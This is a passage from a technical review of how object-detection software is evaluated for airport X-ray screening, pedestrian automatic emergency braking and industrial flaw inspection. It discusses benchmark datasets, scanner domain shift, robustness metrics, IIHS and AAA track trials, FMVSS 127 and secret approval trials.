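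Most of the other collections contain almost no harmless bags. *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports none in OPIXray or EDS, and 949 among the 46,642 scans in its own collection, STCray. A detector tested on such a collection has few chances to raise a false alarm on a harmless bag, so the test shows almost nothing about how many searches the detector would cause at a checkpoint.

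Removing poor-quality images can also make a test easier. *XSeg* started with about 150,000 images and removed those with low resolution, along with nine in ten of those judged too noisy. This is sensible preparation for training, but a worn scanner at a busy station also produces noisy images, and a benchmark without them cannot measure how well a detector handles them.

### Scores on familiar scanners

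*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* reports the fullest comparison so far, testing ten detectors on six image collections under the same rules. No type of network performed best on all six. YOLOv8, a widely used general-purpose detector, had a mean average precision of 0.799 across the collections when a box needed an overlap (IoU) of 0.5 to count. Three versions with added components that other researchers had designed for X-ray images scored lower, at about 0.73. The study's researchers suspect that these components, which had helped older detectors, fit badly into a newer one.

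Co-DETR, a transformer, had the highest average, 0.826. It took 187 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.5 for YOLOv8 on the same graphics card. The delay hardly matters for a screener who looks at each bag for six seconds, but a car whose camera produces a frame every 100 milliseconds could not use a detector that slow.

The overlap cut-off affected the scores even more than the choice of network did. On OPIXray, YOLOv8 scored 0.868 at a cut-off of 0.5 but only 0.413 averaged over stricter cut-offs. A screener who is going to open the bag anyway needs only a rough location, so the first figure is more relevant there. The stricter score matters more in a car, where a box drawn too far away delays braking.

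On PIDray, YOLOv8 scored 0.911 on images with a single prohibited item and 0.797 on images where the item was deliberately hidden. All ten detectors were less accurate on the hidden items. A test set without deliberately hidden items would therefore overstate how well a detector finds items that smugglers hide.

More recent results on the older collections are higher. *CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean average precision of 0.939 on SIXray at the 0.5 cut-off, using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the images serves in turn as the test set. When the detector only had to find prohibited items, without naming them, its recall was 93.9%, meaning it missed about 6 in 100 of them.

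Explosives are harder to detect. Takele and colleagues trained eleven detectors to find the dummy devices in their collection, and the best had a mean average precision of 67.6 out of 100 at the 0.5 cut-off, or 48.9 averaged over stricter ones. Another detector found more of the devices (an average recall of 61.1 against 57.2) but scored only 28.9 for average precision, partly because it raised more false alarms. An airport with enough staff to search the extra bags might still prefer it.

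### A scanner the detector has not met

Each scanner model converts X-ray measurements into colours differently, and machines also change as they wear. *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection* (Tao, Li and Wang, 2022) introduced the EDS dataset to measure how much these differences affect object detection. It has 14,219 images from three X-ray machines, showing 31,654 everyday objects such as bottles, laptops and umbrellas. Testers train a detector on images from one machine and test it on images from another, which gives six pairings.

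In the 2025 comparison, YOLOv8 averaged 0.547 over the six EDS pairings and Co-DETR averaged 0.653. YOLOv8 scored between 0.733 and 0.901 on the other five collections. Part of that gap may come from differences in the objects between collections, and the comparison includes no detector trained and tested on images from the same EDS machine.

*OneFocus* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison for a different kind of program, a vision-language model that answers written questions about an image and can mark where an item is. The STING-BEE model scored 46.5 for locating items in STCray images after training on other STCray images. It scored 38.8 on the same test, about a sixth lower, after training on a separate collection called MMXray. OneFocus, a newer model, scored 43.1 after training on MMXray alone. The two training collections differ in their bags and items as well as their scanners, so the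 drop in STING-BEE's score reflects the combined effect of these differences.

Retraining on the new machine's images would help, but it normally requires people to draw boxes on thousands of them. Adaptation methods try to avoid this labelling. *ALDI-RAY* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) tested one that uses two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. The student learns from labelled images from the old scanner. The teacher marks objects in unlabelled images from the new scanner, and the student has to reproduce these marks on more heavily altered versions of the same images. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the two improve together.

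The table gives mean average precision, out of 100, for each pairing of the three EDS machines.

| Trained on → tested on | No adaptation | Adapted, same network | Adapted, newer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 30.9 | 47.7 | 61.5 |
| 1 → 3 | 42.0 | 59.7 | 76.1 |
| 2 → 1 | 35.2 | 52.7 | 68.9 |
| 2 → 3 | 45.8 | 61.1 | 79.4 |
| 3 → 1 | 46.1 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| 3 → 2 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 71.9 |
| Average | 40.2 | 56.4 | 72.5 |

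With the same network, adaptation added about 16 points on average. The gain may be smaller, because the same paper's results by object type average 49.6 before adaptation and 62.0 after, a difference of about 12. The last column combines adaptation with a newer network, a transformer, and transformers already did comparatively well on unfamiliar machines in the 2025 comparison. Heidari and colleagues give no unadapted score for the newer network. They also give no score for a detector trained and tested on the same machine, so their results don't show what share of the loss adaptation recovers.

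The unlabelled EDS images averaged more than two target objects each. At a checkpoint, almost no bag contains a gun, so a teacher applied to a new scanner's images would have practically no guns to mark. The airport would have to pack and scan test bags to supply them. It would also need labelled images from the new scanner to test the adapted detector, because its weights would have changed and its old test scores would no longer apply.

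Hossain and colleagues tried to make their detector work across scanners by training it to do equally well on several groups of images. SIXray does not record which machine produced an image, so they grouped the images by the appearance of their backgrounds. These groups may reflect what people packed as much as which machine scanned it. The detector also did well without further training on OPIXray and HiXray, an airport collection of everyday items, which is better evidence that it can handle a change of scanner. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately deceive X-ray detectors, a risk that ordinary benchmark scores do not measure.

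### Fog, frost and noise on the road

A driving system can meet clear sun and dense fog on the same morning. Fog weakens the light from an object and adds stray light of its own, and researchers who create artificial fog in photographs commonly use this formula:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

J is the brightness of the object in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and β sets the fog's density. The exponential term describes the same kind of attenuation that X-rays undergo in a suitcase. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, β is about 0.02 per metre, so a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 37% of the normal contrast with the background, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. An average score for "fog" therefore depends heavily on how far away the people in the test images are.

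With such formulas, testers can produce a foggy, snowy or noisy copy of any labelled image without drawing new boxes. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied 15 kinds of damage, including fog, snow, blur and sensor noise, at five strengths to three standard image collections, one of them of street scenes. The detectors kept only about 30% to 60% of their original average precision. Newer detectors are stronger, so the exact figures are out of date, but a developer can repeat the test on any new model in a day.

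Artificial damage changes only one thing, so if a detector finds a cyclist in the clear image and misses her in the foggy copy, the fog is the cause. Real photographs from clear and foggy days also differ in their streets, traffic and cyclists. Real images are still necessary, because a formula reproduces only part of what happens outdoors. Darkening a daytime photograph, for example, does not add oncoming headlamps, reflections on wet asphalt or the blur from a longer exposure, so a detector that passes the artificial night test could still fail on a real night.

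### Which conditions to test

Testing with fifteen kinds of image damage at five strengths is convenient, but these may not be the right conditions for a particular car. Safety engineers want a list of conditions that somebody can defend as complete, and researchers have proposed two ways to write one.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier list of thirty causes of camera problems, in five groups: differences between individual cameras, ageing, use, the environment and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Engineers give each relevant cause a few possible states. A lens, for example, may have no noticeable scratches, scratches that the software can tolerate, or scratches that prevent the software from detecting objects. A grid then lists every combination of states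 within a group, and engineers delete those that cannot occur.

For causes related to use, such as scratches, dirt and a knocked camera, this leaves 108 combinations. The other four groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24, for a total of 252. Each combination becomes part of a written requirement. The usual requirement that the car identify pedestrians in their correct positions from 50 metres away must now hold under the first combination of conditions, under the second, and so on.

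The number 252 depends on treating the five groups separately. A scratched lens may be harmless until the sun is low, and an engineer can catch this only by combining states from different groups. Multiplying the five grids gives about 81 million combinations. Each combination needs 300 trials to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. That makes about 76,000 trials for the separate grids and about 24 billion for the full set. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most important combinations to future work, and they have not yet tested a detector with the method.

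Their list also omits unusual cases, such as reflections that create a ghost image of an object. It excludes causes that only slow the camera or make it lose frames, on the grounds that these do not change the content of an image. But a lost frame delays detection, which can be as dangerous as a blurred image.

The second approach takes human eyesight as the standard. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that any change to an image that leaves people's answers unaffected should leave the software's answers unaffected too. To apply this rule, they need a measure of how much an image has changed for a human viewer. They define the visual change as

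$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of picture quality that equals 1 when an altered image is as good as the original. Hu and colleagues set the visual change to zero if people cannot see the alteration or if it improves the picture.

About 2,000 people looked at original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. The researchers altered the photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. For each alteration, they found the level of visual change at which people's accuracy began to fall significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The software must therefore be at least as accurate on frosted images with a visual change of up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second requirement, with its own limit, is that the software should give the same answer before and after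 the change.

None of 13 image-recognition networks met the requirements with 95% confidence, though several came close. Frost raised the error rate of ResNet50, a standard network, from about 0.4% to 0.9%. The study's largest drop in accuracy was on small, low-resolution pictures, where contrast changes that people tolerated raised one network's error rate from 0.6% to 8.7%. Another network ranked second of seven for accuracy under image compression but last for consistency, because its answers for individual images changed even though it stayed accurate on average.

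The human standard appeals to regulators because it replaces an arbitrary list of alteration strengths with a limit that anyone can understand. However, the requirement only compares the software's accuracy on altered images with its own accuracy on clear ones, so a detector that is equally poor on both passes. In a small illustrative example from Hu and colleagues, a network that recognizes one car in three before and after a change in brightness satisfies the accuracy requirement. A developer would have to add a minimum accuracy.

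The rule also averages over the whole permitted range of change, so good results on light frost can hide bad ones on heavy frost. It sets no requirement for fog too thick for people to see through. A car must still act safely in such fog, perhaps by using a runtime monitor to detect that its camera has become unreliable. The experiment tested only whether a picture contained a car. Finding a half-hidden child in a street scene is harder for both people and software, so the limits would have to be measured again for that task.

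Hu and colleagues check the rule on samples, so their results give no guarantee for images outside the sample. A mathematical proof of robustness would cover every image in a defined set. Testers could use situation coverage to identify the kinds of damage that a camera will suffer, and experiments with people to set how severe each has to be in the test.

### Inspecting parts without examples of defects

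GDXray, a public collection of X-ray images from 2015, contains 19,407 images of castings, welds, baggage and natural objects. But defects are scarce in a well-run factory, and some may never have occurred before. Rafiei and colleagues describe a program for inspecting cast aluminium that its developers trained entirely on simulated X-ray images.

Many inspection programs instead learn only from images of sound parts. They give each new image an anomaly score, which is higher the more the part differs from those examples. Most published tests of this method use ordinary photographs. On the best-known benchmark, MVTec AD, the leading programs had come to score so highly that they often differed by less than a percentage point. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues therefore introduced a harder benchmark in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025), with more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of object,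 including glass vials, sheet metal and walnuts.

The main score in that benchmark, AU-PRO, measures how much of each defect a program marks. At a given threshold, the scorer calculates the marked share of each defect's area and averages these shares, so a tiny flaw counts as much as a large one. The score is the area under part of the curve that plots this average against the share of sound pixels marked by mistake. When the benchmark appeared, the leading programs all averaged below 60%. Some of the benchmark's test images show the objects under lighting that is absent from the training images, which lets developers measure the effect of a new or ageing lamp. The team keeps the answers to the main test images on its own server, so developers cannot tune their programs to them.

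A defect detector trained on one factory production line may not work on another, just as a detector may not work on an unfamiliar scanner. *GDDS* (2024) therefore assembles 16,323 images of solar modules from three production lines, with five kinds of defect. A cracked solar cell rarely hurts anyone, but a manufacturer that inspects turbine blades with two X-ray machines has the same problem.

AU-PRO covers a range of thresholds, but a factory has to choose one. Without examples of defects, engineers can set it only from the scores of sound parts. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 16, three standard deviations above the mean, would give a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 740 sound parts. The miss rate would remain unknown because the engineers have no scores for defective parts.

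If a new lamp raises every score by 3, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The program then rejects 1 sound part in 15, and somebody will soon investigate. If the lamp instead fades and every score falls by 3, false alarms almost disappear, but a crack that used to score 18 now scores 15 and passes. The line appears to run better than before, so the operators have no reason to look for a fault. Passing a few parts with known flaws through the machine every day would reveal the change, if those flaws are close to the smallest that matter.

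### Scores that weight errors by danger

Even a well-chosen set of images gives a misleading result if the score counts harmless and deadly errors equally. The simplest remedy is to give more weight to nearby objects, but how near depends on the vehicle's speed. A car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 69 metres from 100 km/h. If it briefly fails to detect a person 40 metres ahead, it can still stop in time at 50 km/h but not at 100 km/h.

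Other scores therefore use the risk of a collision, which depends on speed and direction as well as distance. The evidence for safety-weighted scores, such as those of Liao and colleagues and Gamerdinger and colleagues, comes mainly from simulations that their designers ran. An independent trial on real driving records would be more convincing.

A third kind of score measures whether an error would change what the car does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run the same planning program twice on each scene, once with the true positions of all objects and once with the detector's output. The planner gives a probability for each place where the car might be at each moment t over the next few seconds. The score adds up the differences between the two predictions:

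$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_t^{\text{true}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{detected}}\right)$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The score uses it to measure how much perception errors change the vehicle's plan. Missing a parked car on the far side of a junction barely changes the plan and adds almost nothing to the score, while missing a cyclist directly ahead adds a great deal. In scenes chosen because the new score and a standard one disagreed about which of two sets of errors was worse, people agreed with the new score 79% of the time.

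With this method, faults in the planner affect the score. If the planner gives too little weight to pedestrians at the kerb, a detector that misses them will lose few marks. The result also applies to only one combination of detector and planner, so a developer who replaces the planner has to run the test again. Average precision has its own faults, but it does not depend on the planner.

Weighting has a statistical cost as well. Suppose that a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are close to the car's path and have a weight of 1, while the rest have a weight of 0.01. Statisticians estimate the effective number of observations like this:

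$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(100 + 99)^2}{100 + 0.99} \approx 392$$

The test set now provides about as much information as 392 equally important pedestrians would. Its score is closer to what matters for safety but much less precise. Collecting another 10,000 ordinary street scenes would add the equivalent of only about 392 more pedestrians. A developer learns far more from finding or staging scenes in which somebody steps into the road.

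## Physical trials: test tracks, screening laboratories and flawed test pieces

Testers on closed tracks use a motor to pull a dummy into the path of a real car. Screening laboratories pack real explosives into suitcases, and inspection centres keep blocks of steel with cracks of known size. These trials are slow and expensive, and a whole programme may yield fewer results than a benchmark does in a minute. But they test the sensor as the manufacturer installed it, the delays in the software and, in a car, the brakes.

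### What the vehicle adds

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published braking ratings for eleven cargo vans and heavy pickup trucks in October 2026. Several of the vehicles had more trouble avoiding a child dummy in daylight than an adult dummy at night. IIHS (2026) reports that in some runs the system detected the child dummy at a distance, then lost it as the vehicle came closer. The institute suspects that the vehicles' tall front ends blocked the view of the short dummy from the sensors, which sit near the rear-view mirror.

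Rough geometry supports this. Suppose a camera is 1.9 metres above the road and 1.8 metres behind the front edge of a bonnet 1.4 metres high. The bonnet hides a child's feet when the child is within 5 metres of the bumper, and everything below the waist within about 3 metres. A van travelling at 12 mph (19 km/h) needs only about 2 metres to stop once it brakes hard, so its software may not yet have triggered the brakes when the child's lower half is hidden. Photographs taken from ordinary cars would not reveal the problem.

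In a track trial, the car's actions also affect what its sensors record next. In a stored video, the next frame is the same whether or not the detector reports a pedestrian. On a track, a car that brakes early keeps the person in view for longer, while one that brakes late is soon too close to avoid them.

### The wrong jacket

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports tests of whether clothing affects automatic braking for pedestrians at night. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the track. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. The crossing was unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux, and the US government recommends 20.

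The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows how much speed those two cars lost on average before reaching the dummy, with headlamps on low beam.

| Car and lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
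| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, unlit | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips, which help human drivers recognize a walking person. More light did not always help. With the dummy in white, the Honda lost 95% of its speed at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux, which would leave it travelling at about 15 km/h. Testing only the darkest and brightest conditions would have missed the best result, and in another car the middle condition could just as well be the worst.

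The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier night test, but the dummy in that test wears a black shirt and blue trousers, so the result did not show how the car would respond to a reflective jacket. The trial tests the system as a whole and therefore does not show why the car failed. The reflective strips may have overexposed the camera image, the network may have given the dummy a low confidence score, or the software may have rejected a correct detection. The manufacturer would have to examine the car's internal records to find out.

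The strips were on black clothing, whereas real safety clothing is usually bright orange or yellow. AAA, the American motoring association, tested such clothing later that year. Its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) covers four cars, each driven at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing its path. By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy in high-visibility clothing. At night, the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) names the Honda Accord as one of the cars that did worse.

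### Six runs per car

When the dummy wore ordinary clothing, the four cars in AAA's trial avoided 60% of night-time collisions. In AAA's 2019 trial, which followed the same procedure, the cars avoided none. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Says Pedestrian Detection Systems ‘Perform Inconsistently’* reports that none of the 2019 systems reacted to the dummy at night. The two trials tested different car models, but chance is unlikely to explain so large an improvement.

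The 60% figure is much less certain. Streetsblog USA reports six runs for each of the four cars, with the Toyota Camry doing best and the Chevrolet Malibu worst. With 24 runs, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points even if every run were independent. Runs in the same car are not independent, and four models are too few to represent all the cars on sale.

Six runs also prove little about a single car. By the zero-failure bound, a car that avoids the dummy in all six could still hit it in up to 39% of approaches, and for five runs the limit is 45%. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* describes a rating based on five runs, but the rating uses the average reduction in speed, which carries more information than a count of hits. If two cars both avoid all five collisions, one that stops 10 centimetres short every time has come close to failing,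 while one that stops 3 metres short probably has not.

This reasoning works for small variations in braking, which show up in the stopping distance, but not for a detector that usually performs perfectly and occasionally fails to detect anyone. Five good stops would not reveal such a fault, so testers need either many more runs or conditions chosen to provoke it.

### The American braking rule

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. It will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires the system to work for pedestrians at vehicle speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. The track tests stop somewhat short of 73 km/h.

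| Pedestrian dummy | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crosses from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child comes out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the car's path, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walks ahead of the car at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

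The car must warn the driver and avoid touching the dummy. Testers run the dark tests with low beams and again with high beams, and other light must not exceed 0.2 lux. The higher speeds make these tests much harder than AAA's. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 28 metres from 60 km/h, so it has to recognize the dummy at twice the distance.

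The child test is mainly a test of delay. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres to the side of the path of the test car's centre. Walking at 5 km/h, the child takes about 1.6 seconds to cover that distance, while a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres. With the same reaction time and braking, the car needs 21 metres to stop. If its camera records ten frames a second, one extra frame of delay adds 1.4 metres to that distance, and the car hits the child. The test surface is dry and grips well, so a car might brake at 9 metres per second squared, but it would still have only about three frames to spare.

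Testers keep the sensors clean and do not drive in rain, in fog or towards a low sun. The track tests therefore leave out most of the triggering conditions that worry safety engineers. The standard separately requires the car to monitor itself for faults, including poor performance caused by a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver.

Two further tests cover false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and then between two parked cars. In both tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Steel plates and parked cars are familiar causes of unnecessary braking, particularly for radar, but passing both tests is little evidence of how often the car would brake for no reason in 10 million kilometres.

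The standard sets no number of runs and allows no contact in any of them. This pushes manufacturers to make their cars more reliable than the tests can prove, because a car that avoids the dummy in 95% of runs has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 runs without contact. FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* says that one of the five vehicles in NHTSA's 2023 trials, the smallest and lightest, passed every test, while the other four each failed at least two scenarios. FLIR sells thermal cameras and would benefit if manufacturers decided they needed better night vision.

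Manufacturers have opposed the rule from the start. Their trade association petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it, and in November 2024 the agency made small changes, including correcting an error in the child test (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The association went to court in January 2025. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, explain that the court paused the case the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule. They also cite NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

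On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is not final, so the 2029 date still stands. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency has also asked for data on false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

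Current cars' poor results show that most cannot meet the standard, but this is to be expected of a rule intended to improve cars and does not settle the argument. The 2023 trials suggest that at least one car could already pass, though its small size and weight may have helped. Manufacturers of heavier vehicles may well need the extra time, but people will be hit by cars that a stricter deadline would have improved.

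### Tests that everyone can read

Car manufacturers know most of these tests in advance. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* lists its pedestrian scenarios and their exact speeds. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings before publishing the test procedures, but postponed the change by a year after manufacturers objected, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). Their objection was reasonable, because engineers cannot design a car to meet a requirement they have not seen.

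Manufacturers can tune their systems to a published test, so good results may not carry over to other situations. In November 2026, AAA tested intersection braking on four 2026 models, and all four avoided a crash in the standardized left-turn tests. When the testers changed the scenario so that another vehicle turned into the car's path, three of the four crashed, according to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026). The second scenario may simply be harder, so the result does not prove that manufacturers tuned their systems to the first. But AAA's research director, Greg Brannon, described a similar pattern to Streetsblog USA after a decade of such trials, saying that cars keep getting better at the standard tests and perform less well outside them.

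Testers can make it harder to tune a system to fixed test conditions by publishing a range of conditions and choosing within it. Standard 127 lets NHTSA use any speed from 10 to 60 km/h in the crossing tests, so a system that works only at 40 km/h will probably fail. Testers could vary clothing in the same way, which matters more than a small change in speed. AAA has asked regulators to add high-visibility clothing to the night tests.

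Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, also publishes its procedures. Its *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019), which covers pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, already had an annex on low light. Since the programme reorganized its ratings for 2026, crash avoidance has been one of four stages, alongside safe driving, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car that does badly loses stars but can still be sold, whereas a new car that fails Standard 127 after the deadline will be illegal to sell in the United States.

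### Approving a baggage scanner

Governments decide which scanners an airport may use, so an airport cannot choose one by its score on a public image collection. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organization of 44 states, coordinates trials through its Common Evaluation Process. Government test centres in several member states follow a shared method, and national authorities receive the results, so manufacturers need not repeat the same trial in each country. Separate standards cover explosives in hold baggage, explosives in cabin baggage, liquids and, more recently, software that detects prohibited items such as guns and knives.

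In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets the requirements. The Transportation Security Laboratory, a government facility in New Jersey, tests machines with live explosives. TSA then tries out successful machines under working conditions, because a scanner that detects well is still of little use at a checkpoint if it jams or needs constant attention.

Explosives and knives need different trials because software detects them in different ways. Juergen Kappler of the manufacturer Smiths Detection told Bahic, in *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, that the company's networks learn the shapes of prohibited items, while more conventional programs look for explosives by density and effective atomic number. A laboratory can vary the mass and thickness of an explosive step by step, as inspection engineers vary the size of a crack. Knife shapes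 don't vary along a single scale, so a trial needs a wide variety of knives.

Both authorities publish the names of their standards and which machines have met them. They keep secret which explosives the trials use and in what masses, the detection rates a machine must reach, and its results. Manufacturers receive the details they need in confidence. Bahic reports, for example, that Smiths Detection certified a hold-baggage scanner to ECAC's standard 3.0 in 2013 and has since upgraded it to 3.1 and 3.2 by software alone. Outsiders can tell from this that the requirements became stricter, but not by how much.

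These details are kept secret because an attacker who knew the smallest mass of explosive a scanner had to detect could carry slightly less, or divide a larger amount between several bags. Knowing which knives the software often misses would be just as useful. Car makers do not face this problem, since pedestrians do not try to avoid being detected by a braking system.

Withholding detailed trial results mostly limits knowledge of the miss rate. An airport that screens 10,000 bags a day can measure its own false alarm rate. If the rate is 5%, one day's count gives it to within about half a percentage point. For misses, the airport has to rely on a certificate that shows only that the machine passed. Researchers cannot check whether detectors that score well on the PIDray or SIXray image collections also do well in approval trials, which would be one of the most useful facts about those collections.

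Approval trials matter more as people look at fewer bags. Smiths Detection offers what it calls alarm-only viewing, in which screeners see only the images that the software has flagged, so they cannot catch a threat that the software missed. If the software misses 5% of threats, the checkpoint misses at least 5%. The laboratory trial therefore becomes the main evidence that the miss rate is low enough.

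### Blocks with hidden cracks

Inspection engineers call their approval process qualification, and the nuclear industry has developed it furthest. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) divides the evidence into a technical justification and a practical trial on test pieces. The technical justification is a written argument, based on physics, modelling and earlier results, that the method should find the flaws that matter. The trial can be blind, meaning the inspectors do not know where the flaws are, or open, meaning they do. An open trial shows whether the equipment and procedure can find the flaws at all.

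The American nuclear regulator requires plants to follow the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Under the code, inspectors and their procedures must pass trials on test blocks, and the organizers keep the positions of the flaws secret. The blocks include sections without flaws, because otherwise an inspector who reported a crack everywhere would get a perfect detection score.

ENIQ published guidance on machine learning in 2021 that fits learned software into its existing scheme. Blind trials suit a neural network well in principle, since they do not depend on anyone understanding its weights. They are also easier to compromise, because a network trained on recordings from a test block can memorize every crack in it, whereas a human inspector who sees the block twice may remember only one or two. The organizers must therefore keep the blind recordings away from the developer,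 even after a failed attempt, when the developer will most want to see what went wrong.

The way a workshop makes its test pieces can also mislead a network. If the workshop welds a cracked insert into a sound block, the edge of the insert may produce faint echoes. A network trained on such blocks could learn to detect these echoes and pass a trial on other blocks from the same workshop, yet miss natural cracks, which have no insert around them. Including some flawed parts removed from service guards against this, though such parts are rare and sometimes radioactive.

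Repetition means something different for software. Given the same recording, a network with fixed weights normally produces the same output, so running it twice adds nothing. Scanning the block again adds a little, because the probe's position and contact change slightly, but a new crack is usually worth more. The spreads from the weld experiment by Xia and colleagues, 14.9 microns between cracks and 2.1 between repeat inspections, show how much more. For one inspector, the standard error of the average depth at which a crack becomes detectable is

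$$\sqrt{\frac{14.9^2}{c} + \frac{2.1^2}{cr}}$$

where c is the number of cracks and r is the number of inspections of each. Thirty cracks inspected once give a standard error of 2.7 microns. Ten cracks inspected three times give 4.7, for the same number of inspections. Those figures come from people looking at simulated images, but a network is likely to vary even less between repeat scans, so the argument for buying more cracks should be at least as strong.

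### When the software changes

A trial result applies only to the software version tested, so developers have to freeze the network's weights before a blind trial and keep them unchanged afterwards. Retraining on a few hundred new images can change the network's response to every image. A retrained network might find 29 of 30 cracks, as the old one did, but miss a different and perhaps larger one.

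The three sectors handle this differently, partly because different people control the tests.

| | Cars | Baggage scanners | Nuclear inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | Regulators, insurers and consumer groups | Government security authorities | Qualification bodies and industry test centres |
| What the developer knows | Scenarios and speeds or speed ranges | Requirements, but not the packed bags | Types and sizes of flaw, but not the flaws in blind pieces |
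| Repetitions | Five or six in the published night trials; no set number in Standard 127 | Secret | Limited mainly by the number of flawed pieces |
| After an update | Standard 127 contains no requirement to repeat the track tests | The authority decides how much to test again | Engineers requalify whatever the change could affect |

European car regulation is stricter about updates than the American standard. United Nations Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system and, if it does, to go back to the authority. The manufacturer still makes the first judgement, and it is hard to predict which of a neural network's behaviours an update will leave unchanged.

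The conflict between speed and testing is sharpest in baggage screening. Nuctech, another scanner manufacturer, told Bahic that it can respond to new threats within weeks by sending updated models to machines already in use, and that its models go through independent tests under ECAC and national standards. If every update needed a full laboratory trial, scanners might miss a new kind of weapon for months. But without such trials, an update that improved the detection of one weapon could make the software worse at finding another without anyone at the checkpoint noticing.

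A test centre for scanners or inspection systems can keep the raw data from its suitcases or cracked blocks and run each new software version on it in minutes, instead of repeating the physical trial. This works as long as the hardware and its settings have not changed. The centre has to limit the number of attempts, because a substandard version can pass by chance. If each such version had an independent 5% chance of passing, a developer who submitted ten would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Adding new bags or blocks from time to time stops developers from gradually fitting their software to the old ones.

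Recordings are less useful for cars. If the new software brakes a third of a second earlier than the old, the rest of the recording shows an approach that would no longer happen. A developer can replay the recording up to the point where the two versions first act differently, but must then simulate the rest or drive it again.

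## Experiments with people who work alongside automated detection

Airports and factories often have a person check the detection software's output, expecting that person to correct its errors. For example, if the software misses 25% of bombs, a screener misses 20%, and their misses are independent, only 5% of bombs get through when staff search every bag that either one flags. But a screener who knows that software is also checking the bags may search less carefully, and one who has seen hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss alarms. Psychologists have measured both effects, mostly by testing professional screeners on simulators.

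### Skill and willingness to reject

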